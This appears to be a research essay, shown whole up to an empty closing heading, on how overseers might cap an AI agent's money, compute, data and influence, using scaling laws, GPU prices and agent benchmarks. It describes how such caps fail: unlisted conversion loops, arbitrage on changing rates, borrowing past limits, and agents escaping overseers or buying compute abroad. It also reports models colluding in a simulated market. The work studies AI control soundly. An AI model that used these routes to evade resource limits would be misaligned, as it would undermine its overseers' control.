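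The more that conversion loses, the more choice the overseer has in setting the weights. A round trip from money to compute and back preserves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the money, which is also the ratio between compute's lowest and highest weights. *Consistent Price Systems under Model Uncertainty* (2014) states the general result for markets, that the set of consistent prices has an interior exactly when round trips between assets always lose value. If a round trip kept 99% of the money, the overseer would have to get the weight right to within about 1%, but a slightly wrong weight would let through only a slight excess.

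### Safe caps and exact caps

The overseer probably cares about the weighted total only because there are certain holdings the agent should never reach. A joint cap is safe if the agent can't convert any allowed holding into a forbidden one. It is exact if it also allows every holding that the agent can't convert into a forbidden one.

An exact cap is easy to find when there is only one limit. If the agent must never have more than 100 money, the overseer should count each holding as the most money the agent could get for it. That gives weights of 2 for compute and 0.8 for influence. If the agent must never have more than 40 compute, the same method gives

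0.4 × money + compute + 0.32 × influence ≤ 40

which amounts to a weight of 2.5 for compute when money weighs 1. The right weight for compute therefore depends on which resource the overseer is worried about.

With several limits, a single total may not be enough. Suppose the agent must never have more than 100 money, 45 compute or 70 influence. The exact rule consists of three totals:

money + 2 × compute + 0.8 × influence ≤ 100

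0.4 × money + compute + 0.32 × influence ≤ 45

0.6 × money + 1.5 × compute + influence ≤ 70

An agent with 50 money and 25 compute satisfies all three limits, since it could reach at most 100 money, 45 compute or 67.5 influence. Suppose one weighted total, capped at 100, has to enforce these limits. Money must weigh at least 1, or the agent could hold more than 100 of it. Compute must weigh at least 100/45, or about 2.22, or the agent could hold more than 45. But then 50 money and 25 compute count as at least 105.6, so the cap forbids a harmless holding. Any one weighted total that enforces these limits has this fault. Weights of 1 for money, 100/45 for compute and 100/70 for influence give a total that is at least safe.

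The conflict goes away if conversions lose no value. The weighted total then stays constant, a property Murata calls conservativeness. If every resource also converts into every other, the three totals are multiples of one another, so only the tightest limit matters. When conversions lose value, it's not clear why an overseer should insist on a single total, since three totals can be computed from the same measurements and avoid the single total's unnecessary strictness.

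### Missing conversions, changing rates and debt

The theorem covers only the conversions on the list. Suppose the overseer has missed that the agent's supporters will donate processor time, so that one unit of influence yields 0.5 compute. The best route on the list gave only 0.32. With the new conversion, influence must weigh at least half as much as compute. If the overseer had chosen weights of 2.5 for compute and 0.8 for influence, an agent with 125 influence would have a weighted total of exactly 100. It could convert the influence into 62.5 compute and raise its total to about 156. If influence had weighed 1.5, the cap would still have held, because the 0.5 compute gained from each unit of influence would add only 1.25 to the total. Choosing weights well inside the range can therefore keep the cap valid even when the list omits some conversions.

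The weights can't account for every set of conversions. If one unit of compute yields 1.5 units of influence, and one unit of influence yields 0.7 units of compute, then converting compute into influence and back returns 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 units, and the agent can repeat this to keep gaining compute. Omitting a single conversion when setting the weights can therefore remove the limit entirely. This seems the most serious practical weakness of a joint cap, since the list of conversions has to cover every one the agent might learn to make.

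A weighted cap can fail when rates change, even if the list is complete. Suppose a unit of compute costs 2.5 units of money and sells for 2 today, but next month costs 5 and sells for 4. Neither month has a growth loop, but an agent that buys 40 units of compute for 100 today can sell them for 160 next month. An agent can also benefit from falling prices by waiting to buy more compute than today's bound allows. A fixed weight for compute works over the whole period only if the highest selling price does not exceed the lowest buying price. If an overseer instead updates the weights each month, agents will go over budget without having done anything.

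*No-arbitrage and closure results for trading cones with transaction costs* summarises a 2004 theorem by Walter Schachermayer that covers this situation in markets with changing exchange rates. Such a market has no risk-free profit, even with slightly smaller transaction costs, if and only if there is a "strictly consistent price process", a set of weights that varies with time and events but always stays strictly inside the permitted range. These weights give a weaker guarantee than a cap. *On the Existence of Shadow Prices* (2011) uses weights that form a supermartingale, meaning that their expected future values never exceed their present ones. If holdings can't be negative, the expected weighted total never rises either, but an agent's actual total can still rise through luck.

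Debt also invalidates the limit of B/wᵢ on individual holdings, which assumes that no holding is negative. An agent that starts with nothing and borrows 1,000 money can buy 400 compute. With compute weighted at 2.25, its total is −1,000 + 900 = −100, which is within any budget, yet it can use all 400 units. If the agent can borrow at most D, its compute can't exceed (B + D)/c, where c is compute's weight. With a budget of 100, a credit line of 500 and compute weighted at 2.5, that limit is 240 units instead of 40. An overseer who relies on a joint cap therefore has to limit borrowing as well.

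### How hard it is to check for a forbidden holding

*Checking marking reachability with the state equation in Petri net subclasses* (2020) notes that linear programming can determine whether weights exist in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the problem's size. The overseer can also use the weights to rule out particular actions. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) gives a test for totals that conversions conserve, and the same reasoning works for totals that never rise. If an action needs resources whose weighted total exceeds the agent's starting total, the agent can never take it. For example, a plan that needs 30 compute and 30 influence at the same time has a total of 75 + 50 = 125 at the highest weights, so an agent that starts with 100 money can't carry out the plan.

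The test can't show that a plan is possible. For that, the overseer has to solve what Petri net theorists call the coverability problem, which asks whether an agent with given holdings can reach at least a target amount of every resource. When conversions come in whole units, this is very hard in the worst case. Richard Lipton showed in 1976 that it can take an amount of memory exponential in the size of the problem, and Charles Rackoff showed in 1978 that this much is always enough. Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Coverability in VASS Revisited*, improved Rackoff's analysis and obtained an algorithm with a running time of

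n^(2^O(d))

where n is the size of the problem and d is the number of resources. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. The time is therefore doubly exponential in the number of resources, so each resource added to the list can be very expensive.

Fixing the list of conversions in advance doesn't necessarily make it easier to decide whether an agent can reach at least the target amounts. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks, 2025) cites a proof that, for one fixed list, this problem is still at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Deciding whether the agent can reach exactly the target amounts is far harder still, but an overseer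 rarely needs to do so, because an agent with 61 units of influence is no less worrying than one with 60.

These results sound worse than they are, because much of the difficulty comes from absurdly long plans. Esparza (2019), in *Petri Nets*, presents Rackoff's proof for nets where each conversion uses and makes at most one unit of each resource. If the agent can reach the target at all, it can do so in at most

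(2n)^((k+1)!)

conversions, where k is the number of resources and n is one more than the number of units in the target. With three resources and a target of 60 units, that is about 10⁵⁰ conversions. With four resources it is about 10²⁵⁰. No agent will carry out a plan of that length, so an overseer could reasonably check only plans short enough to finish. In the worked example, an agent with 100 money reaches 60 influence in 30 conversions, by buying ten lots of compute and turning them into twenty lots of influence. Agents face hard planning problems of their own, too. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, treat the problem of finding the best plan for an agent that can hold only so many resources, which is NP-complete, so a real agent may miss routes that an exhaustive check would find.

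One standard method works backwards from the forbidden holding. If that holding is 60 influence, the agent could reach it by converting 2 compute into 3 influence, so an agent with 57 influence and 2 compute is one step away. So is an agent with 59 influence and 2 money. The overseer adds these to a list of dangerous holdings and keeps looking for holdings one step behind those on the list, dropping any that are at least as large in every resource as an existing entry. Esparza proves that this process always ends. An agent is dangerous if it has at least as much of every resource as some entry on the final list. Künnemann and colleagues note that many programs based on this method work well in practice.

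The method assumes that having more resources never removes an option. Some real rules break that assumption, such as a scheme that sells cheap compute only to agents that have none. Esparza notes that coverability becomes undecidable when conversions can require a holding to be zero, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

A faster check works for resources that divide finely, such as money and processor time. *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem* (2016) describes nets that allow fractional conversions, where reachability can be decided in polynomial time. The agent can do anything in fractions that it can do in whole units, so if it can't reach the forbidden holding in the fractional version, it can't reach it in reality. If it can reach the holding in the fractional version, the overseer has found either a real danger or a plan that fails because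 the agent can't buy half a unit.

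## The measured exchange rate between compute and data

The conversion rates in the previous section were invented and stayed the same however much the agent converted. Researchers have measured how far compute can replace training data, and this rate changes a great deal with the amounts involved. An agent can train a language model on less text if it uses more compute. This is mostly substitution rather than conversion, since the extra compute doesn't produce text. Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for another model to train on, comes closer to a true conversion.

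### From a loss formula to an exchange rate

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and models with lower loss generally do better on other tasks too. A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the resources that go into training. For the best-known one, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

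L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little text. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND.

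If an overseer cuts the agent's data, the third term grows. To keep the same loss, the agent has to shrink the second term by the same amount, which takes a larger model. Solving for N gives the compute needed at each amount of data:

C(D) = 6D × (A / (L − E − B/D^β))^(1/α)

The rate is simpler for small changes. If a is the model term A/N^α and b is the data term B/D^β, a 1% cut in data requires about βb/(αa) percent more parameters to keep the loss at L. Since the agent also processes 1% fewer tokens, compute rises by about βb/(αa) − 1 percent. This is zero at the compute-optimal point, αa = βb, where the agent reaches L with the least possible compute. An agent at that point can therefore give up a little data with almost no extra compute.

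Larger cuts eventually become impossible. Even an infinitely large model leaves the data term in place, so the agent can't reach L unless B/D^β is less than L − E. The least data that could suffice is therefore

D_min = (B/(L − E))^(1/β)

and the compute required grows without limit as D approaches this floor.

The formula also implies a minimum amount of compute for reaching a given loss. Beyond the compute-optimal point, an agent that uses more text to reach the same loss trains a smaller model for longer and uses more compute in total. Developers often accept the extra training compute because small models are cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But an agent under a compute cap can't make up the shortfall just by collecting more text of the same kind.

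### The rate for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and had been trained with about the same compute on a quarter as much text.

Suppose an agent wants to match Chinchilla's loss with half the data. With the constants printed in 2022 (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), Chinchilla's model term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163. Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2^0.28, or 1.21, which adds 0.035 to the loss. To keep the loss unchanged, the model term has to fall to about 0.049, which takes 4.9 times as many parameters. Training that larger model on half the tokens takes about 2.5 times the original compute. Under this formula,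 no model of any size can match the loss with less than 0.32 trillion tokens, the point at which the data term alone equals 0.083 + 0.163.

Those constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The answers for Chinchilla depend heavily on which constants one uses:

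| Constants | Compute to match Chinchilla with half the data | With a quarter of the data | Data floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 2.5 times | about 550 times | 0.32 trillion tokens |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.9 times | about 33 times | 0.27 trillion tokens |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.2 times | 3.7 times | 0.19 trillion tokens |

The rows differ so much because they place Chinchilla at different points on the curve. The re-fit puts the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla had, so the first cuts in data require very little extra compute. The 2022 constants put it at about 70, which would mean Chinchilla was already short of text and even the first cuts would require a lot of extra compute. The re-fit deserves more trust because it matches the recovered data better and agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

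On the re-fit, an agent with plenty of compute could use about 20% more of it to get around a cap that halved its data. With a cap of 0.2 trillion tokens, just above the floor, it would need more than 1,000 times as much compute. No single weight for data in a joint cap could be right along the whole curve. In the other direction, no amount of extra text would save even 0.1% of Chinchilla's compute on the re-fit. With the constants printed in 2022, the agent could save about 16%, but it would need nearly twice as much text.

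The floor is also the least certain number in the table. On the re-fit, matching Chinchilla with a quarter of the text would take a model of about a trillion parameters, while the largest model in the fitted runs had 16 billion. The floor itself assumes an infinitely large model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

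### Reading the same text again

So far the agent has read each token once. The obvious way to use more compute on a fixed text is to read it several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that formulas like Hoffmann's don't distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. If repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, there would be no floor, because an agent could increase D forever without new text.

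Repeated tokens are at first nearly as good as new ones. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Their largest model ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. According to the 2024 re-fit, making up a gap of that size at Chinchilla's loss would take roughly 1.4 times the compute, much less than the 3.7 times needed to make up for removing three quarters of the text by enlarging the model alone.

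With more repetition the value fades. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first epoch, Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the text is worth

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text and sixteen are worth about 10.5, but no number of epochs is worth more than 16. The researchers apply a similar discount to parameters when a model is too large for its unique text, so repetition lowers the data floor by less than a factor of 16.

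An agent that goes this far in substituting compute for data needs far more compute. With 100 million unique tokens, about what remains after filtering a standard web collection for Basque or Slovenian, the best models needed around 7,000 times the compute of the compute-optimal single-epoch run, and their loss was less than half as high. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested only on natural-language tasks.

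Two 2026 papers suggest that this formula is too generous. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They found that too much repetition makes the loss rise, because the model overfits, which means that it learns accidents of its training text that don't carry over to other text. Their simplest formula counts repeated tokens in full but adds a penalty of

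P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty is worse for large models and small datasets. In one test, they fixed the unique text at 500 million tokens and the compute at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained the model that each formula picked as best. Muennighoff's formula picked 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while their own most detailed formula picked 2.2 billion parameters and three. The second model was clearly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

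*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps the shape of Muennighoff's formula but lets R* vary. In experiments on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, R* fell as models grew and as the amount of text per parameter rose. At 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's fit implies that endless repetition makes a text worth about 20 times its length in fresh text to the smallest model and about 5 times to the largest. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, the fit gives about 1.6 times. If that extrapolation were right, compute would be a poor replacement for data in large models.

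That extrapolation spans more than a factor of 100 in model size, and it may well be too pessimistic. Qin's formula predicts a gap of about 2% for the run in which Muennighoff's team measured a loss 0.5% higher. The two teams used different text and training settings, which might explain some of the difference.

### Fixed data and unlimited compute

Both formulas describe particular ways of training, and better methods can extract more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for training quadruples each year. They therefore asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute.

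Their baseline, with epochs and parameters increased until neither helped further, reached a loss of 3.75. They then made two main changes. First, they increased weight decay, a standard method of keeping parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. This prevented overfitting, so increasing model size kept improving results. (Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut their penalty by about 70%.) The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling.

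The headline result, that the combined method needs 5.17 times less data than the baseline, is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each and was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the baseline. If each member made 16 passes over the text, as the team's tuning rule suggests, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, over 10,000 times the compute needed to train a compute-optimal model once on the same text. However, the agent doesn't have to run the whole ensemble afterwards. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text that an ensemble of eight had generated, and this model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

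Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar factors. It is unknown whether these factors hold for trillions of tokens, and the results of Qin and colleagues give some reason for doubt.

Changing the model can also affect the rate. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens in any order instead of always predicting the next one. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, report that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when unique text is scarce and training continues for many epochs. In their largest test, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to randomly dropping tokens during training, and finds that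 ordinary models could match that gain with similar techniques.

A looped model runs the same layers several times on each token. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that this extra computation per token reduced the text required so much that total training compute also fell, at least for models trained well past the compute-optimal point. An agent that discovers such a method needs less of both compute and data, so an exchange rate that an overseer measured with older methods would be out of date.

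### Turning compute into text

An agent can also use compute to write new training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started from 200 million tokens of web text and had an existing 8-billion-parameter model rephrase each document up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the mixture needed 1.48 times less real text to reach a given loss, and the gain seemed to level off at 32 versions. When they split each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece leads to the next, the factor rose to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

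Part of that gain may not come from compute. The rephrasing model was trained on a vast amount of other text, and some of what it learned could have passed into the documents it wrote. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, and expect that a model trained on the same limited text could do the rephrasing if it had enough data and compute. They didn't test this, because a model trained on so little text can't follow instructions reliably. For an overseer who caps data, the more immediate problem is that anyone with access to a capable model also has indirect access to the text it was trained on.

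Qin and colleagues also tried rephrasing, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write the paraphrases. Rephrasing worked better than repetition for small models with little text, but their fit suggests that it does almost nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or more with large amounts of text. They did not count the compute used to write the paraphrases, so the true exchange rate is worse than their results imply.

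### Model collapse and the replies to it

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which models get worse as developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when the training data is entirely synthetic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages, in which models first lose the rare parts of the original data and later produce a narrow range of outputs that no longer resembles it.

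*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces model collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data. For example, if a word makes up one token in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 tokens will lack it about 37% of the time. If the next model trains only on a sample without the word, it cannot learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. *Position* (2025) distinguishes between replacing the data in each generation, which eliminates the real data after one step, and adding to it, which keeps the real data available as a shrinking share of the total. The paper argues that collapse isn't inevitable even when this share approaches zero. Small-scale experiments by Kim and colleagues in 2025 support this reply. A new model trained on a mixture of real text and text generated by an earlier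 model of the same size did considerably better than the earlier model.

*Context Collapse* cites a stricter result, a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. That would matter to an agent that hoped to grow its dataset indefinitely by writing more text, but less to one that wants only a modest gain from a fixed store of real text, which is what the rephrasing experiments measured.

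### Whether the floor survives

All of these methods reduce the minimum amount of data needed, but none seems to eliminate it. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that the best loss attainable with unlimited compute still follows a formula of the form E + A/D^α, where D is the amount of data and α is about 0.23 for their best method. Reaching any given loss above E therefore still requires a minimum amount of data, however many models an agent trains and however large they are. Qin and colleagues also found that the value of repeated and rephrased text levels off.

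Theory also suggests a floor, because computation can't create information about the world that isn't already in the agent's text, its tools or the models it uses. In the language of resource theories, that information is a monotone as long as the agent takes in nothing new. The experiments are consistent with this, since they show that ordinary training leaves much of the information in a text unused. Nobody knows how much is left to extract. An agent that can run experiments, search the web or buy data isn't bound by the floor, because it can bring in new information.

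The floor probably matters least for general text, where the same facts and patterns appear in many documents. An agent that loses half of its web pages loses far less than half of the information in them, and existing models can supply much of what is lost. Specialised data is often scarcer. Lovelace and colleagues name mathematics, code and languages with few speakers online as areas where developers have enough compute to use far more text than is available.

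Compute can replace some data even in mathematics, where data is scarce. In another 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly more than the 39.2% that a single model had reached with 73 billion tokens. The team reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of that gain came from better training settings, which the comparison model didn't have, and the starting model had already learned from a great deal of general text.

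Private records are different because much of their content can't be inferred from anything else. If a ten-digit account number appears only in a bank's files, an agent without those files has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, however much compute it has. The loss formula doesn't capture this because it averages over all the text, and one missing number barely changes the average. An agent could perhaps learn how bank customers behave in general from published research and more compute, but to empty a particular account it needs the number itself.

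## Money, compute and research labour

Compute has a market price, so its exchange rate with money is easier to measure than its exchange rate with data. Developers rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, by the hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 for an Nvidia H100, an older chip still in wide use. The median advertised price was $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius had just raised its own rate from $3.85 to $4.50.

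An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run uses 40% of that, each GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP would then take about 410,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.1 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Making up for halving the data would take about 20% more compute on the 2024 re-fit, which would cost somewhat over $200,000.

These prices were falling in 2025, and in June Amazon cut its rate for H100 machines by about 44%. In 2026 they dipped in the first quarter, as the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) describes, and then rose. Another Russian article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), cites prices from the tracker Silicon Data of just under $2 for the H100 in January and close to $3 in August. Prices rose faster for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January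 of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. By 28 November the B200 had an implied price of $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

An agent that rented an H100 at the median advertised price and resold the time at the transaction price would keep about 78% of its money. But an agent that leased one for a year in January at $2 an hour, and could sublet it in August for close to $3, would gain nearly 50% on each remaining hour. This is the problem of changing rates from the discussion of joint caps, and in 2026 rates changed enough to make any fixed weight for compute wrong within months.

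### Where money fails to buy compute

A cloud provider can refuse to sell compute to a customer who is able to pay. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an agent with its own funds still depends on a particular host or an account tied to someone's identity. Whoever controls that host or account can shut the agent down however much money it has. An identity check at the point of sale may therefore do more to contain an agent than a high price.

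Export controls seem to be a weaker barrier for small buyers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, yet the price-reporting firm SMM publishes quotes for renting them there. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists the highest rent for an H100 machine in the Yangtze River Delta as 85,000 yuan a month. If the machine holds the usual eight chips, that is about 15 yuan, or roughly two dollars, per chip-hour, which is no more than customers pay elsewhere. A buyer who wanted 10,000 chips might face very different terms.

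At the largest scale, money buys more compute only once data centres have been built. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Buying data

Data has no similar market, and the few disclosed prices are hard to compare. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. That payment settled claims about past copying and didn't license future use. Earlier in the same case, the judge had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, so the same book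 could cost $3,000 or the price of a used copy, depending on how the buyer obtained it.

Buyers usually can't get their money back, because licences tend to forbid resale. Private records often aren't for sale.

### What agents earn

Turning compute into money is the uncertain half of the loop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the condition for an agent to pay its own way:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

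Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the best-known test, which the testing company Andon Labs designed. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and has to set prices, order stock, deal with dishonest suppliers and handle refunds. It starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

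Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August on a version of the test in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the standard test, though competition probably reduced what anyone could earn in this version.

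Whether that is a profit depends on the cost of running the model. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, and the agent's instructions price them at $100 per million, for a total of $6,000 to $10,000. If the simulator deducts this from the balance, Opus 5 made over $10,000 after paying for its output. If it doesn't, and Opus 5 wrote as much as other models, the output would cost more than half of the gain and perhaps nearly all of it.

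Agents have done worse with real customers. In Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Futurism describes a later trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They began with $1,000 and lost it on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anthropic said in December 2025 that newer models and better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks in its own shops, but a profit on snacks may not cover the cost of running the model. Staff time costs money too. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it checked almost every customer interaction by hand and ran further AI models to watch the agents. An agent that had escaped its overseers would avoid that expense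 but also lose their help.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tested agents more broadly, on 240 projects that human freelancers had completed for pay. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Those agents are now a year out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Longer jobs pay more, but AI agents fail at them more often. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports the length of task that a model completes half the time. An agent attempting a task four times that long succeeds once in 16 attempts if its risk of failing stays constant. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* compares this with the case where the risk declines as the task goes on. At a typical rate of decline (a Weibull exponent of 0.7), the agent succeeds about once in six attempts. Someone also has to check which attempt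 succeeded, and the post treats the cost of checking as the main constraint on an agent's earnings.

None of these tests shows an agent with real customers reliably earning more than its full running cost. Even an agent that did would not necessarily have a growth loop, because its surplus would have to buy something that earns as well as the first investment did. A vending agent with twice the compute still has one machine and the same passers-by. To grow, it would need another site and another contract, and if many copies did the same, they would compete for customers. Rising rents for chips also raise the amount an agent must earn. Still, the best simulated results make a self-financing agent plausible in a favourable niche, so an overseer would be unwise to assume that agents will keep failing as they did in 2025.

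### Compute and research labour

Laboratories can substitute compute for researchers and vice versa. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. It is near 0 when two inputs hardly replace each other and well above 1 when they do so easily. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. An elasticity of 2 would mean that laboratories use 2% more compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

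The two specifications give nearly opposite results. The first counts raw compute and gives an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and staff good substitutes. The second assumes that research requires experiments close in size to the newest models, and counts how many of those a laboratory can run. Its estimate is −0.10, a negative value that the theory doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra staff are useless without extra experiments.

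Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and laboratories bought far more of it, which looks like substitution. But the newest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at close to their scale became more expensive relative to staff. Laboratories kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

The high estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes. The second specification also has a weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90%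 of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change the elasticity, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could change it a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't resolve the question, because its model assumes that research tasks are complements and the paper leaves experiments to future work.

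A company with too few chips can hire people to do research. An AI agent's own labour runs on compute, so a cap on its total compute reduces both its compute and its labour, and it would have to pay humans to do the research. METR has estimated that cost for one contest, in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 buys a gain of about 4%. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same task, and they contributed little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, similarly describe agents as picking low-hanging fruit.

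Laboratories are nonetheless buying a lot of this labour. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human work, $600 would buy about four hours of a person's time.

Much useful research also needs little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, which rent for about $16,000 a month at October's price. Barnett counted only published experiments, so including failed ones would raise the compute required. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same cap would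 block more of the newer ones.

Extra compute is a poor replacement for missing information. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 194 failed programming attempts, giving them every combination of extra compute, a specification of the task, and feedback from tests. Each model then made one revision. Extra compute raised the share of hidden tests passed by between less than one and 13 percentage points, with more capable models gaining less. The specification added 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

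### Whether research feeds itself

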